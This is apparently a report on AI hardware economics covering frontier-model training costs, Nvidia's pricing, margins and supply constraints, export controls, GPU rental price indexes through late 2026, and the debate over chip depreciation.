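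Other developers have reported similar numbers. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) collects several of them, and *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) gives the figure for Llama 3.1. The last column applies DeepSeek's $2 rate to all of them, though the chips differ.

| Model | Developer | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | 2.1 million (H100) | $4.2 million |
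| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 2.8 million (H800) | $5.6 million |
| Apertus-70B | Swiss universities | About 6 million (H200) | $12 million |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 30.8 million (H100) | $62 million |

Training Llama 3.1 took 11 times as many GPU-hours as training V3, although V3 performed as well or better. Nearly all of the difference comes from V3's mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some of the model's parameters for each token. The two models were trained on similar amounts of text, but Llama used all 405 billion of its parameters for each token, 11 times as many as V3 used.

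*LLMs4All* (2025) compares the $5.6 million for V3 with $50 million to $100 million for GPT-4 and calls V3 significantly more cost-efficient. But OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, more than two years before V3, and V3 took about a sixth of the compute. If training methods improve by a factor of 2.8 a year, the slowest of the estimates quoted earlier, two years of progress would cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of eight. V3 was better than the original GPT-4, so DeepSeek probably beat the trend, but by far less than the factor of a thousand suggested by the comparison with companies' annual spending.

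In a September 2025 *Nature* paper, DeepSeek reported that turning V3 into R1 had cost another $294,000, again at $2 per GPU-hour. That brings the total for the two models to just under $6 million. The company also said it had used older A100s for preparatory experiments on smaller models. It still gave no cost for its wider research, the main omission from the original figure.

Spending on AI chips and data centres kept growing through 2026, although investors who sold Nvidia's shares had assumed that cheaper training would mean fewer chip sales. DeepSeek itself wanted more chips. Its chief executive had said that money was never the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem" (quoted in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*).

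### Experiments and failed runs

Nobody can estimate a lab's spending on experiments from the finished model's parameter count and training tokens, because neither number reflects the configurations that the lab tried and dropped. DeepSeek reported that no serious setback forced it to return to an earlier checkpoint while training V3, but this describes only that run and doesn't rule out earlier failed attempts.

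Cottier and colleagues dealt with the problem by multiplying the compute of the final run by a factor between 1.2 and 4, with a median of 2.2. This raised the hardware cost of developing GPT-4 to $90 million. They based the range on a handful of cases:

- For GPT-3, the smaller versions that OpenAI described in its paper add 14% to the compute of the main run. This is a minimum, because it leaves out failures and unpublished experiments.
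- The OPT-175B team put its total cost at roughly twice that of the largest run.
- BLOOM's final run used only 37% of the whole project's energy, which implies a factor of 2.7.

These models date from 2020 to 2022, and two of them came from unusually open projects that set out to train one large model. A company with a permanent research programme may spend far more on experiments. Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI's final runs exclude derisking runs. Judging by OpenAI's reported spending, final runs probably took only a small share of its R&D compute in 2024.

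Even complete accounts wouldn't settle what one model cost, because research for one model often helps with the next. For example, DeepSeek lists $10,000 for post-training V3, a stage in which it trained V3 to imitate the reasoning of a model from the R1 series, but its cost table has no entry for developing the R1-series model. Including all of that development cost would overstate the cost of V3, since DeepSeek also used the R1 work for a separate product, but leaving it all out understates the cost.

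Cottier and colleagues also left out training data, loan interest and the data-centre building. Omitting the building matters more for an owner than for a tenant, who pays for it through the rent. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that servers make up 60% of the total cost of owning a one-gigawatt AI data centre. Running costs add only $0.9 billion a year to the $38 billion spent up front.

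### Forecasts of billion-dollar runs

Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei made the most widely quoted forecasts of training costs, and raised or restated them several times. In a 2023 conversation published by the investment firm a16z, he said the most expensive models cost about $100 million to train. He repeated that figure in April 2024 and said models then in training cost closer to $1 billion, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO believes leading AI models will soon cost up to ten billion dollars*. ITPro's *$100 billion to build an AI model?* and the trade publication DCD reported two later versions of his forecasts.

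| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 2023 | About $1 billion | Several billion, perhaps $10 billion | | |
| Amodei, April 2024 | Close to $1 billion, for models in training | $5 billion to $10 billion | $5 billion to $10 billion | |
| Amodei, later in 2024 | Close to $1 billion, for models in training | $10 billion to $100 billion, at some point from 2025 to 2027 | | |
| Amodei, November 2024 | About $1 billion, give or take a factor of three | A few billion | Possibly above $10 billion | $100 billion clusters |
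| Highest estimate for one known run | $50 million (Llama 3.1) | $500 million (Grok 4) | $0.75 billion to $1.5 billion (GPT-6 Astra, at H100 rents) | |

Amodei's $1 billion forecast for models in training was fairly close. Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025, near the end of the period he had given, and probably cost hundreds of millions of dollars each. His $10 billion forecast was much too high. He said at the Council on Foreign Relations in 2025 that "now we're getting to" training costs of that size, but no known run had come near them by December 2026. One reason is the shift to reinforcement learning, as with GPT-5.

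The forecasts are much more accurate as predictions about the cost of clusters, which is how Amodei presented the $100 billion figure in November 2024. Epoch AI's estimate of Colossus 2's cost had reached $47 billion by late 2026. At the same cost per gigawatt, Microsoft's Wisconsin site would cost about $87 billion at its expected 2028 size.

The estimates also hold up as predictions of a lab's total spending, which includes experiments and serving customers. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (2026). Amodei had meanwhile become openly cautious about buying compute. In February, Fortune's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* (2026) reported that he was warning of the danger to companies whose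 growth forecasts turned out wrong.

For single runs, a simple trend line was more accurate than the industry insider's forecast. Cottier and colleagues started from $40 million for GPT-4, applied growth of 2.4 times a year, and projected that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027.

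## Supplier records: chip prices, margins and shortages

Estimates of the cost of a training run depend on chip prices, but Nvidia doesn't publish prices for its data-centre products, and large buyers negotiate theirs in private. The available figures come from an executive's remark, from bank analysts, or from dividing the estimated cost of a cluster by its number of chips. Nvidia's quarterly accounts are a more reliable source, because they give its total sales and production costs.

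### What buyers pay

For the H100 generation, the estimated $7 billion cost of Colossus's hardware works out at $35,000 per chip, including servers and network.

Nvidia introduced its next generation of GPUs, Blackwell, in 2024. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said a Blackwell GPU would cost $30,000 to $40,000. Tom's Hardware reported that Huang later said the price would vary because Nvidia would not be selling just the chip.

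Most Blackwell revenue has come from servers and complete racks, which are cabinets of chips wired to work as one large machine. A rack of the newest generation, Vera Rubin, holds 72 GPUs and 36 general-purpose processors (CPUs), according to Nvidia. In May 2026, the investment bank Morgan Stanley estimated that a hyperscaler would pay about $7.8 million for one, compared with about $4 million for a rack of GB300s, the last version of Blackwell, Tom's Hardware reported. Zafar's *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million* reports a later estimate of $9.1 million for the Vera Rubin rack from Bernstein, a rival bank.

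| Product | GPU alone | GPU with its share of the server or rack | Rack of 72 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | | $35,000 | | Estimated cost of Colossus, March 2025 |
| B200 | $30,000 to $40,000 | | | Huang's remark in 2024, later qualified |
| GB300 | | $56,000 | $4.0 million | Morgan Stanley, May 2026 |
| Vera Rubin | $55,000 | $108,000 | $7.8 million | Morgan Stanley, May 2026, before volume shipments |
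| Vera Rubin | | $126,000 | $9.1 million | Bernstein, later in 2026 |

Memory accounts for much of the price increase from the GB300 rack to the Vera Rubin rack. Morgan Stanley estimated that the new rack contains $2,001,600 of memory, 435% more than the old one, according to PC Gamer's *A single Nvidia Vera Rubin rack is estimated to cost $7,803,148*. The GB300 rack would contain about $374,000 of memory, and the difference of $1.6 million makes up over 40% of the price increase. Other parts became more expensive too. Wallstreetcn's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Rack Priced at $7.8 Million, Double That of Blackwell!* (2026) lists increases of 233% for printed circuit boards and 82% for the substrates that the chips sit on.

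A higher price per GPU doesn't necessarily make computing more expensive. Nvidia advertises that Vera Rubin can train a model with a quarter as many GPUs as Blackwell. A run would then need a quarter of the racks at about twice the price each, which would halve its hardware cost. But this relies on the seller's own figure, and the actual saving depends on the utilisation a lab achieves.

### What a GPU costs to make

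Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* breaks down the cost of producing one Blackwell chip. High-bandwidth memory is the largest item at $2,900, and advanced packaging costs $1,100. The logic die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic, costs under $960, less than 15% of the total. The remaining $1,400 or more covers units spoiled during packaging and the other parts of the module. Epoch AI based the estimate on public reports, analysts' figures and teardowns. It covers the finished module but not the server.

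Gross margin is the share of revenue left after production costs. For the B200 alone, gentic.news gives Epoch AI's figure as 82%, which implies a selling price of about $35,600, in the middle of Huang's range. Nvidia reported a lower margin, 74.8%, on everything it sold in the quarter to 25 October 2026. Racks also contain CPUs, network equipment and cooling, which probably have lower margins than the GPUs. If GPUs made up two-thirds of a rack's price at an 82% margin and the other parts made up a third at 60%, the rack's overall margin would be about 75%.

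Of every $100 that customers paid Nvidia that quarter, about $25 covered production and $8 covered research, sales and administration. The other $67 was operating profit.

Expensive memory could reduce that margin. Epoch AI's figure for the B200's 192 gigabytes of memory works out to about $15 per gigabyte. Bernstein expects HBM4, the type used in Vera Rubin, to cost $53 per gigabyte in 2027. At that price, 192 gigabytes would cost $10,200, more than the whole B200 costs to make. To earn the same dollar profit on such a chip, Nvidia would have to raise the price from $35,600 to about $42,800, and its margin would still fall from 82% to 68%.

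Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, told investors in November that the company's gross margin would drop to 71% or 72% in the quarter to January 2027, then recover to 72% or 73% over the following year. The figures come from Eastmoney's *英伟达财报电话会* (2026), a Chinese summary and partial translation of the call. For comparison, SemiAnalysis put the margin on the H100 above 85% before Blackwell went on sale.

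### Which step was the bottleneck

An Nvidia GPU passes through these steps on its way to a data centre:

1. TSMC prints the processors on silicon wafers.
2. SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron makes memory chips and stacks them into HBM.
3. TSMC or another packaging company mounts the processor and the memory stacks side by side on a layer of very fine wiring. TSMC calls its version of this step CoWoS.
4. The packager attaches the assembly to a substrate, a small, dense circuit board that connects it to the rest of the server.
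5. Testing companies check the finished unit.
6. Foxconn and other manufacturers build it into servers and racks.

Packaging was the main bottleneck in 2023 and 2024. CoWoS, the packaging process that joins processors to their memory, had been a niche product before the AI boom, and Nvidia could not use finished processors without it. HBM was also already in short supply.

By 2026 memory had become the main constraint. Each generation of AI chips needs more of it, and the B200 carries 2.4 times as much as the H100. Epoch AI's *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs* finds a shift toward memory across chips designed by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, and forecasts that memory's share of component costs will rise further in 2026. The racks also need large amounts of ordinary memory outside the GPUs. On Nvidia's August call, Kress described "extreme pricing conditions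 in memory" and said prices had risen more than the company expected. In *What Nvidia's Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania*, Martin (2026) quotes Kress as acknowledging that the AI build-out itself was causing much of the shortage.

### Why capacity takes years to add

To increase output, a supplier has to fit out factory space, wait for specialised machines and prove to customers that the new line makes reliable parts. Even expanding an existing site is slow. In November 2026 the Taiwanese company Kinsus agreed to expand the substrate capacity it reserves for Nvidia more than 3.5-fold. Nvidia says production should begin in the second half of 2027, but the target for the additional capacity is the third quarter of 2028, nearly two years after the agreement.

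Expanding one step of chip production doesn't help much if capacity at the next step stays the same. In October 2026 Nvidia announced deals with six suppliers of substrates, packaging, chip testing and optical parts, with the new capacity due in 2027 and 2028. *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* (Uko, 2026) puts Nvidia's commitments in the billions of dollars.

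Suppliers want such commitments because a factory planned during a boom may open in a slump, and a customer that promises to buy takes on part of that risk. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Nvidia's supply commitments had reached $390 billion by November, up from $279 billion a quarter earlier. Memory alone accounted for $160 billion in August, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion*.

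### Growth of 70% and demand met at 70%

Nvidia's revenue doubled in a year despite the shortages.

| Quarter ending | Revenue | Data-centre revenue | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $57.0 billion | $51 billion | 73.4% |
| July 2026 | $96.2 billion | $89 billion | 75.0% |
| October 2026 | $115.8 billion | $107.6 billion | 74.8% |
| January 2027 (Nvidia's forecast) | $130 billion, give or take 3% | | 71% to 72% |

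The forecast for the January quarter is $130 billion, 12% more than the previous quarter, but the January quarter has 14 weeks instead of the usual 13. Adjusted to 13 weeks, the forecast is about $121 billion, which is 4% growth.

In August 2026 Kress said customers' forecasts implied that Nvidia's revenue would double in fiscal 2028, which ends in late January 2028 and so roughly matches calendar 2027. Nvidia forecast less growth, saying "we expect to grow approximately 70 percent as we are supply constrained."

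Some of the trade press turned this into a different claim. Chen (2026), in *Nvidia demand nearly doubles as supply meets only 70%*, writes that Nvidia could meet only about 70% of customer demand. But if this year's sales are 100, doubling would take demand to 200 and growth of 70% would take supply to 170. Supply would meet 170/200, or 85%, of the demand that customers had forecast.

Analysts expected Nvidia's revenue to be about $411 billion in fiscal 2027. The next year's revenue would be $699 billion if it grew 70% and $822 billion if it doubled. The shortfall is therefore about $123 billion, in line with Martin's "more than $100 billion". If Nvidia could meet only 70% of demand, the shortfall would be twice as large.

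On the November call, Kress raised the growth forecast to about 75%, citing more support from suppliers. The revenue base for that growth had also risen. *Nvidia says Q4 sales—the first Jensen-free quarter—will beat Wall Street targets* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that Nvidia's October revenue and January forecast were above analysts' expectations by about $7 billion and $5 billion respectively. Growth of 75% on a base of about $423 billion gives $740 billion, some $40 billion more than the August forecast implied. Nvidia's supply agreements now run to the end of the decade, according to *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026).

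Revenue growth is a poor guide to how many machines Nvidia will ship. In the extreme case where Vera Rubin racks replaced every GB300 rack at Morgan Stanley's prices, revenue could grow by 75% while the number of racks fell by about 10%. The total computing power shipped would still rise, because each new rack is much more powerful.

### Who gets the scarce chips

According to Eastmoney, Nvidia says it charges customers uniform prices and allocates scarce chips first to those with sites ready and funding in place. Shilov reports that rising costs have also led Nvidia to revise its pricing for fiscal 2028.

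If Nvidia's description of these private contracts is right, a large order gets a customer an earlier place in the queue but no discount. Hyperscalers are well placed to get early delivery because they have cash and a steady supply of powered buildings. They accounted for $60 billion of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue in the October quarter. According to Kerravala, they put Vera Rubin into service in about a month, half the time its predecessor took. Nvidia expects the leading AI labs to provide about 15% of its data-centre revenue this year. A lab without its own sites depends on its cloud provider's place in the queue, although Nvidia now helps some customers finance land, power and buildings.

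Large buyers can also get some parts without going through Nvidia. Morgan Stanley expects the price of a Vera Rubin rack to fall to about $6.7 million if a hyperscaler buys the memory modules itself, which only a company with its own memory contracts can do.

Smaller customers buy through resellers, and their waiting times vary widely. One reseller told Martin that an ordinary business might wait 8 to 12 months for equipment. Another said that Dell and MSI were quoting 12 to 16 weeks for a project, while Supermicro could ship certain models in about two weeks because it had bought stock in advance. Supermicro had taken the risk that those machines would go unsold.

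Nvidia gains the same kind of advantage over rival chip designers when it commits money to suppliers, because rivals can't use the capacity that Kinsus dedicates to Nvidia, even if they later offer more.

### Checking the seller's account of demand

Nvidia benefits from describing demand as far ahead of supply, since that encourages customers to order early and investors to expect growth. The customer forecasts it cites are also weak evidence, because a company that expects rationing has a reason to ask for more than it needs and can withdraw its forecast without penalty.

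Most of the demand that Nvidia forecast in late 2025 was real. That November, its executives cited "visibility" into $500 billion of spending on its most advanced chips over the next 14 months, according to Fortune (2025). Data-centre revenue for the last three quarters of that period should total about $317 billion, if the January forecast holds and data centres keep their 93% share of sales. Revenue in each of the two earlier quarters was presumably between the $51 billion of the October 2025 quarter and the $89 billion of the July 2026 quarter. The total would then be between $420 billion and $495 billion, slightly below the forecast. If the $500 billion also counted chips that Nvidia had shipped earlier in 2025, the company beat the forecast comfortably.

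The supply commitments are stronger evidence than executives' statements that Nvidia believes its own forecast, because Nvidia loses money on them if demand fails. At a margin of 72.5%, revenue of $740 billion would mean production costs of about $200 billion, so commitments of $390 billion cover almost two years of production at the fiscal 2028 rate. The forecast could still be wrong. The November figure also came before the full quarterly filing, which Nvidia delayed by several weeks.

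Buyers' statements support the claim about prices. Epoch AI notes that Microsoft attributed about $25 billion of a planned $190 billion in capital spending to higher component prices, and that Meta raised its 2026 range by $10 billion for the same reason. About 13% of Microsoft's planned spending therefore buys no additional equipment. Both companies chose to pay more rather than order less, as one would expect if they were short of computing capacity. But capital-spending plans don't show how many chips a company wanted but couldn't get, so the evidence for the size of the shortfall still comes from Nvidia's own statements.

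### Chips from Google, Amazon and AMD

A margin of 75% gives large customers a strong reason to look for other suppliers. In May 2026 Morgan Stanley estimated what a one-gigawatt data centre would cost with different chips. Its figures for Nvidia were $33 billion with GB300s and $41 billion with Vera Rubin.

| Chip | Estimated cost per gigawatt | Known volume | Main known users |
|---|---|---|---|
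| Google's TPU | $27 billion (seventh generation) | Almost 4 million H100-equivalents of all generations | Google, Anthropic |
| Amazon's Trainium | $15 billion (Trainium3) | 818,000 H100-equivalents at New Carlisle alone | Anthropic, Amazon |
| AMD's Instinct | | OpenAI agreed in October 2025 to take six gigawatts over several years | OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft |

Chips differ in how much computing power they provide per gigawatt. Epoch AI estimates that the Nvidia chips at Abilene provide about 1.24 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt of IT power, while the Trainium chips at New Carlisle provide 0.79 million. If the newest chips did no better per watt, Trainium3 at $15 billion per gigawatt would cost about $19,000 per H100-equivalent, compared with $27,000 for GB300s. Trainium's price advantage would shrink from 55% per gigawatt to about 30% per H100-equivalent, which is still large. Amazon,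 as the owner, gets the saving first, and a tenant such as Anthropic benefits only to the extent that Amazon passes it on.

Software further limits buyers' choice of chips, as with AMD's MI300X. SemiAnalysis judged that Google's TPU was the only hyperscaler chip able to compete with Nvidia's. A lab with enough engineers can adapt its software to several kinds of chip, as Anthropic has. It can then take whatever capacity is available and bargain with each supplier.

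Chips from Google, Amazon and AMD do little to relieve the shortage, because they also need HBM and advanced packaging. A lab that switches to Google's TPUs may pay less per unit of computing, but Google has to buy memory in the same market as Nvidia.

### Export controls

US export controls prevent some buyers from competing for restricted chips. In October 2022 the US government restricted sales to China of chips that combined high computing speed with fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, the chip DeepSeek used to train V3. A stricter rule in October 2023 also covered the H800, so Nvidia designed the much slower H20. In April 2025 the government began requiring licences for the H20 too, then said a few months later that it would grant them.

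Permission to sell to China did not restore Nvidia's sales there. On Nvidia's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), Kress said that large Chinese orders never came, and blamed geopolitics and growing competition within China. Nvidia's revenue still doubled over the following year. As long as supply limits sales, customers elsewhere can use the capacity that China would have used.

The export controls hurt Chinese labs more. These labs can buy domestic chips, but those do much less computing per megawatt, for example at Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia.

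On a call on 17 November 2026, Nvidia told investors that its board had set up a committee to oversee national security and export controls, and raised its growth forecast to 75%. The call took place two days before the new US export rule of 19 November, so the forecast is not evidence of the rule's effect. Unmet demand gives Nvidia's sales some protection if it loses customers. If customers' August forecasts were genuine and still held, supply would meet 175/200 of demand, and Nvidia could lose buyers representing an eighth of that demand without selling fewer chips.

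## Rental prices and how long chips keep their value

Nvidia's claim that demand exceeds supply rests mostly on private forecasts from its customers. Rental prices are a partial check on that claim because they show what people will pay to use a chip now. They also help establish how many years a chip keeps making money, which the profits of the companies buying chips depend on.

### Who rents chips, and for how long

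SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, from March 2026, divides the market by length of contract.

Short-term rentals last from an hour to three months. On-demand customers can stop at any time and pay a posted price, which the provider changes only occasionally. Spot rental is usually cheaper, but the provider can take the machine back. The research firm AIMultiple notes that spot rates don't include the cost of restarting interrupted work.

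Reserved contracts run from three months to about three years. The two sides negotiate them privately, and the customer often pays around a quarter of the price in advance. Most of these customers are smaller labs and companies that build products on AI models.

Contracts of four or five years are mainly for the big labs, which rent 50 megawatts or more at a time, enough for about 24,000 GB300s. The owner is often a neocloud, which likes these contracts because banks will lend against them. Sometimes a hyperscaler leases the capacity from the neocloud and rents it to a lab.

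The price depends heavily on the length of the commitment. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares what data-centre companies receive per megawatt. The last column converts those figures to approximate per-GPU amounts, using SemiAnalysis's ratio of 480 GB300s per megawatt.

| Commitment | Owner and customer | Revenue per megawatt per year | Per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three to six months | CoreWeave, various | About $40 million | $9.50 |
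| 90 days' notice after an initial period | SpaceX, to Anthropic and Google (HSBC's estimate) | $22 million to $50 million | $5.20 to $11.90 |
| Three years | IREN, various | Over $20 million | $4.80 |
| Five years | IREN, to Nvidia | $18.2 million to $18.7 million | $4.30 to $4.40 |
| Five years | Nscale, average | $13.45 million | $3.20 |
| Five years | IREN, to Microsoft | $9.7 million | $2.30 |

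The gap is partly a discount for commitment, since an owner with a five-year tenant takes little risk, and partly a result of timing. IREN signed with Microsoft in November 2025, when rents were near their lowest, while the short contracts reflect the 2026 shortage. Cape Fear Advisors estimated that building such a site, spread over five years, costs $8.6 million to $11.4 million per megawatt per year. At $9.7 million, the contract would roughly repay construction by the time it ended, and the owner's profit would depend on revenue from the chips afterwards.

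### How the indexes differ

Several price indexes measure different parts of the rental market. SemiAnalysis publishes two for the H100. Its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes the composite index as an hourly weighted average that draws heavily on prices from cloud companies and marketplaces. The index gives hyperscalers more weight than neoclouds, and an automated filter removes implausible jumps. The one-year contract index uses a monthly survey of more than 100 buyers and sellers and reports the range of the middle half of prices. Ornn, a trading platform for computing capacity, tracks completed rentals.

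Indexes can disagree on whether rental prices are rising or falling. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the composite fell from $2.84 to $2.80 an hour while the midpoint of the one-year range rose 38%, from $1.70 to $2.35. On-demand H100s had sold out by February, so many posted prices were for machines nobody could get. Posted prices can also be higher than what customers pay. In mid-October 2026, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) put the median advertised price at $3.53, 29% above an index of transactions.

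A few unusual deals can move an index of completed deals. According to *SDH100RT SDB200RT Silicon Index*, an unofficial guide, Ornn's H100 index and a rival from the data company Silicon Data both stood at about $2.64 in late May 2026. Silicon Data's index had risen gradually to that level, while Ornn's had jumped to about $3.20 and then fallen.

The one-year survey is the best long series because most rental business is done under contract. SemiAnalysis has a commercial interest, since it sells price data and helps arrange some of the rentals, but that work also gives it access to deals outsiders never see.

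### The price of an H100 from 2023 to 2026

| Period | Composite index | On-demand | One-year contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | | | $2.70 to $3.40 |
| First quarter of 2024 | $5.78 | | $2.50 to $3.10 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $3.91 | $2.85 to $3.15 | $1.90 to $2.10 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | $3.34 | $2.50 to $3.00 | $1.80 to $2.10 |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $2.20 to $3.00 | $1.45 to $1.95 |
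| January 2026 | $2.82 | $2.20 to $3.00 | $1.50 to $2.05 |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | Sold out | $2.00 to $2.70 |
| April 2026 | | Sold out | $2.10 to $2.70 |

In 2023 H100s were scarce and rents were high. Over the next two years cloud companies installed far more of them, and by March 2025 Patel, Chen and Nishball (2025) were describing H100 rentals as a buyers' market. Owners competed to keep their machines rented before the next generation, Blackwell, arrived. Most people in the industry expected Blackwell to push H100 rents down further because it does the same work for much less money.

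Rents stopped falling in October 2025. SemiAnalysis gives two reasons for the recovery. Demand grew faster than expected, first from companies running models that anyone can download and then from agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code, which work through long tasks and use far more computing than a chatbot. Supply also fell short of expectations because memory prices soared in January 2026, server makers raised their prices by even more, and some cloud companies delayed or dropped their plans. By March, almost nobody had H100s to rent out for any length of time.

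Other indexes cover the period after April, though their levels aren't strictly comparable with the survey's. 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, reports that Ornn's price rose from $2.69 to $3.28 in the month to 7 September, as companies that couldn't get enough newer chips turned to old ones. The transaction index that EconoTimes cites was back at $2.74 by mid-October. On 22 November the newspaper *Sing Tao Daily* reported that H100 rents were nearly 60% higher than a year earlier. It also mentioned tighter credit as an explanation for the rise. If cloud companies can't borrow to buy new chips, the old ones become scarcer even when demand isn't growing.

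### The fall of November 2026

On 30 November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported that a sudden surplus had left servers unsold and was testing the assumption that demand for Nvidia's chips was unlimited. Most of the figures in the table come from Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*. The first figure comes from SemiAnalysis, as reported in 凤凰网's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026).

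| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| B300 and GB300 contracts (SemiAnalysis) | Down 10% in November, the first monthly fall on record for most contract types |
| B300 (Ornn) | Down 24% since mid-October |
| H200 (Ornn) | Down 16% since early November |
| B200 (Ornn) | Down about 9% since early November |
| SpaceX's price for small Blackwell clusters | From between $15 and $15.50 an hour to between $10 and $12 |
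| SpaceX's price for H200s from early 2027 | About $5, compared with a market price of $6.53 |

The H200s belong to a cluster of about 50,000 that Anthropic decided not to keep renting. Colossus 1 also has about 50,000 H200s, so they are probably the same chips.

Less than two weeks earlier, Nvidia had told investors that shortages would hold its growth to about 75% in the coming year. Both accounts can be true. Nvidia was talking about new chips for delivery over the next year, mostly to very large customers, while the falling prices are for capacity that already exists or will open within months, much of it in small lots.

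Short-term rental prices were also extreme before the fall, because for most of 2026 nearly all new capacity went straight into five-year contracts, leaving few shorter deals. Then several new sources of supply appeared at once. An Nvidia programme with smaller cloud companies is bringing more than 600 megawatts into service, mostly for contracts of one to three years. SpaceX is building 3 gigawatts, some of it for short-term rental. About 300 megawatts previously rented to overseas customers also needs new tenants because of the US export rule of 19 November.

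Those 300 megawatts would power about 144,000 GB300s, less than 1% of the 23.3 million AI chips that JPMorgan expects manufacturers to ship in 2027. Adding that many chips can matter a great deal in a market where almost all capacity is already under contract, but it would hardly affect Nvidia.

Elon Musk said that rents were falling for deployments of roughly 5,000 GPUs or fewer but rising for some tightly connected clusters, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX's Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026). SpaceX's price list is consistent with the first claim, since the cut brought small customers down to about what Anthropic and Google already paid. The second claim is harder to check because none of these indexes separates clusters by size or network, and Musk has an interest in high rents. The very large cluster of 50,000 H200s, on offer at 23% below the market, is some evidence against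 it. But Musk also publicly asked to rent GB300s that were already running, to serve Grok users and free Colossus 2 for training, which a company would have little reason to do if it thought chips were plentiful.

Rents are also falling from a high level. SpaceX's $5 an hour for an H200 is still more than Ornn's price of $4.56 on 7 September. Morgan Stanley estimates that a GB300 costs a hyperscaler $56,000, including its share of the rack. Rented 80% of the time at $10 an hour, it would bring in about $70,000 a year. Even at $5 an hour, it would recover the $56,000 in about 19 months, excluding the costs of power, networking and the building. Rents could fall a long way before buyers stopped ordering, so a 10% drop is weak evidence against Nvidia's claim.

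Unsold servers are stronger evidence of a surplus than Nvidia's revenue or its customers' forecasts. Nvidia counts a sale when it ships to a server builder or cloud company, even if no one ends up using the machine, so its revenue would be slow to show a surplus. Customers made their forecasts when rents were rising, and some had already overestimated their needs. Brokers told The Information that AI start-ups were quietly trying to pass rented capacity on to others (*Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*).

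Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, argues that the industry loses more and more on each sale because chip rents rose during 2026 while token prices plunged. Parekh puts the fall in Anthropic's token prices at 49% since late August. Falling token prices don't quite prove that losses are growing, since better software lets a chip produce more tokens an hour. If output per chip doubles, halving the price leaves revenue per chip-hour unchanged. Phillips also reports that growth in customers' total spending has slowed sharply, and that is a more serious threat to rents.

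The November figures look to me like the end of an extreme shortage of short-term rentals. A glut would lower rents for large clusters and lead to cancelled orders, and neither had happened by early December.

### Why useful life matters to profit

In its accounts, a company that buys a chip spreads the price over the chip's useful life, and the portion charged each year is called depreciation. A longer useful life means a smaller yearly charge and a higher reported profit.

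Suppose a GPU costs $50,000 installed and the owner rents it out 80% of the time. To recover the price, each rented hour must bring in:

- over six years: $50,000 / (6 × 8,760 × 0.8) ≈ $1.19
- over three years: $50,000 / (3 × 8,760 × 0.8) ≈ $2.38

Owners also pay for power, staff and the building. At the October 2025 low, when an H100 rented for $1.70 an hour, an owner who expected six years of use had $0.51 an hour left for these costs after depreciation. An owner who expected three years was losing $0.68 an hour before paying them.

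At the March 2026 rate of $2.35, the same GPU brings in about $16,500 a year. If the company assumes a six-year life, annual depreciation is $8,300 and it reports a profit of about $8,100 before running costs. If it assumes three years, depreciation is $16,700 and it reports a small loss, although the cash it receives is the same. If it assumes six years and the chip is worthless after three, it has to write off the remaining $25,000 at once.

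### The dispute over depreciation

In November 2025 Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, accused the big technology companies of inflating their profits by depreciating their chips over too many years. Nvidia releases new chips every year or so, and Burry thought two to three years was a realistic life. He estimated that the companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

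The companies' annual reports give these lives for servers, as of 2025:

| Company | Useful life | Latest change |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Five years for some servers, six for the rest | Cut from six for some servers in January 2025 |
| Meta | Five and a half years for most | Raised from five in January 2025 |
| Microsoft | Up to six years | Raised from four in its 2023 financial year |
| Google | Six years | Raised from four in 2023 |
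| CoreWeave | Six years | Raised from five in 2023 |

In the same month, Amazon shortened its estimate of how long its servers would remain useful, while Meta lengthened its estimate. Amazon said that technology was developing faster, particularly in AI. Meta's change cut its 2025 depreciation by about $2.9 billion. Both estimates are averages over many kinds of server, and AI chips could well wear out or go out of date sooner than the rest.

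Nvidia's Colette Kress responded that month, telling investors that A100s shipped six years earlier were still running at full utilisation. That slightly overstates their age, since the A100 launched in 2020. CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, said that its A100s were fully booked and that it had rented out a batch of H100s again at 95% of the original price.

Rental prices are a better guide than full booking to how well GPUs keep their value. An H100 uses roughly $0.10 of electricity an hour, so an owner will keep renting it out even at prices far too low to recover what it cost. GPUs can therefore stay fully booked after losing much of their value.

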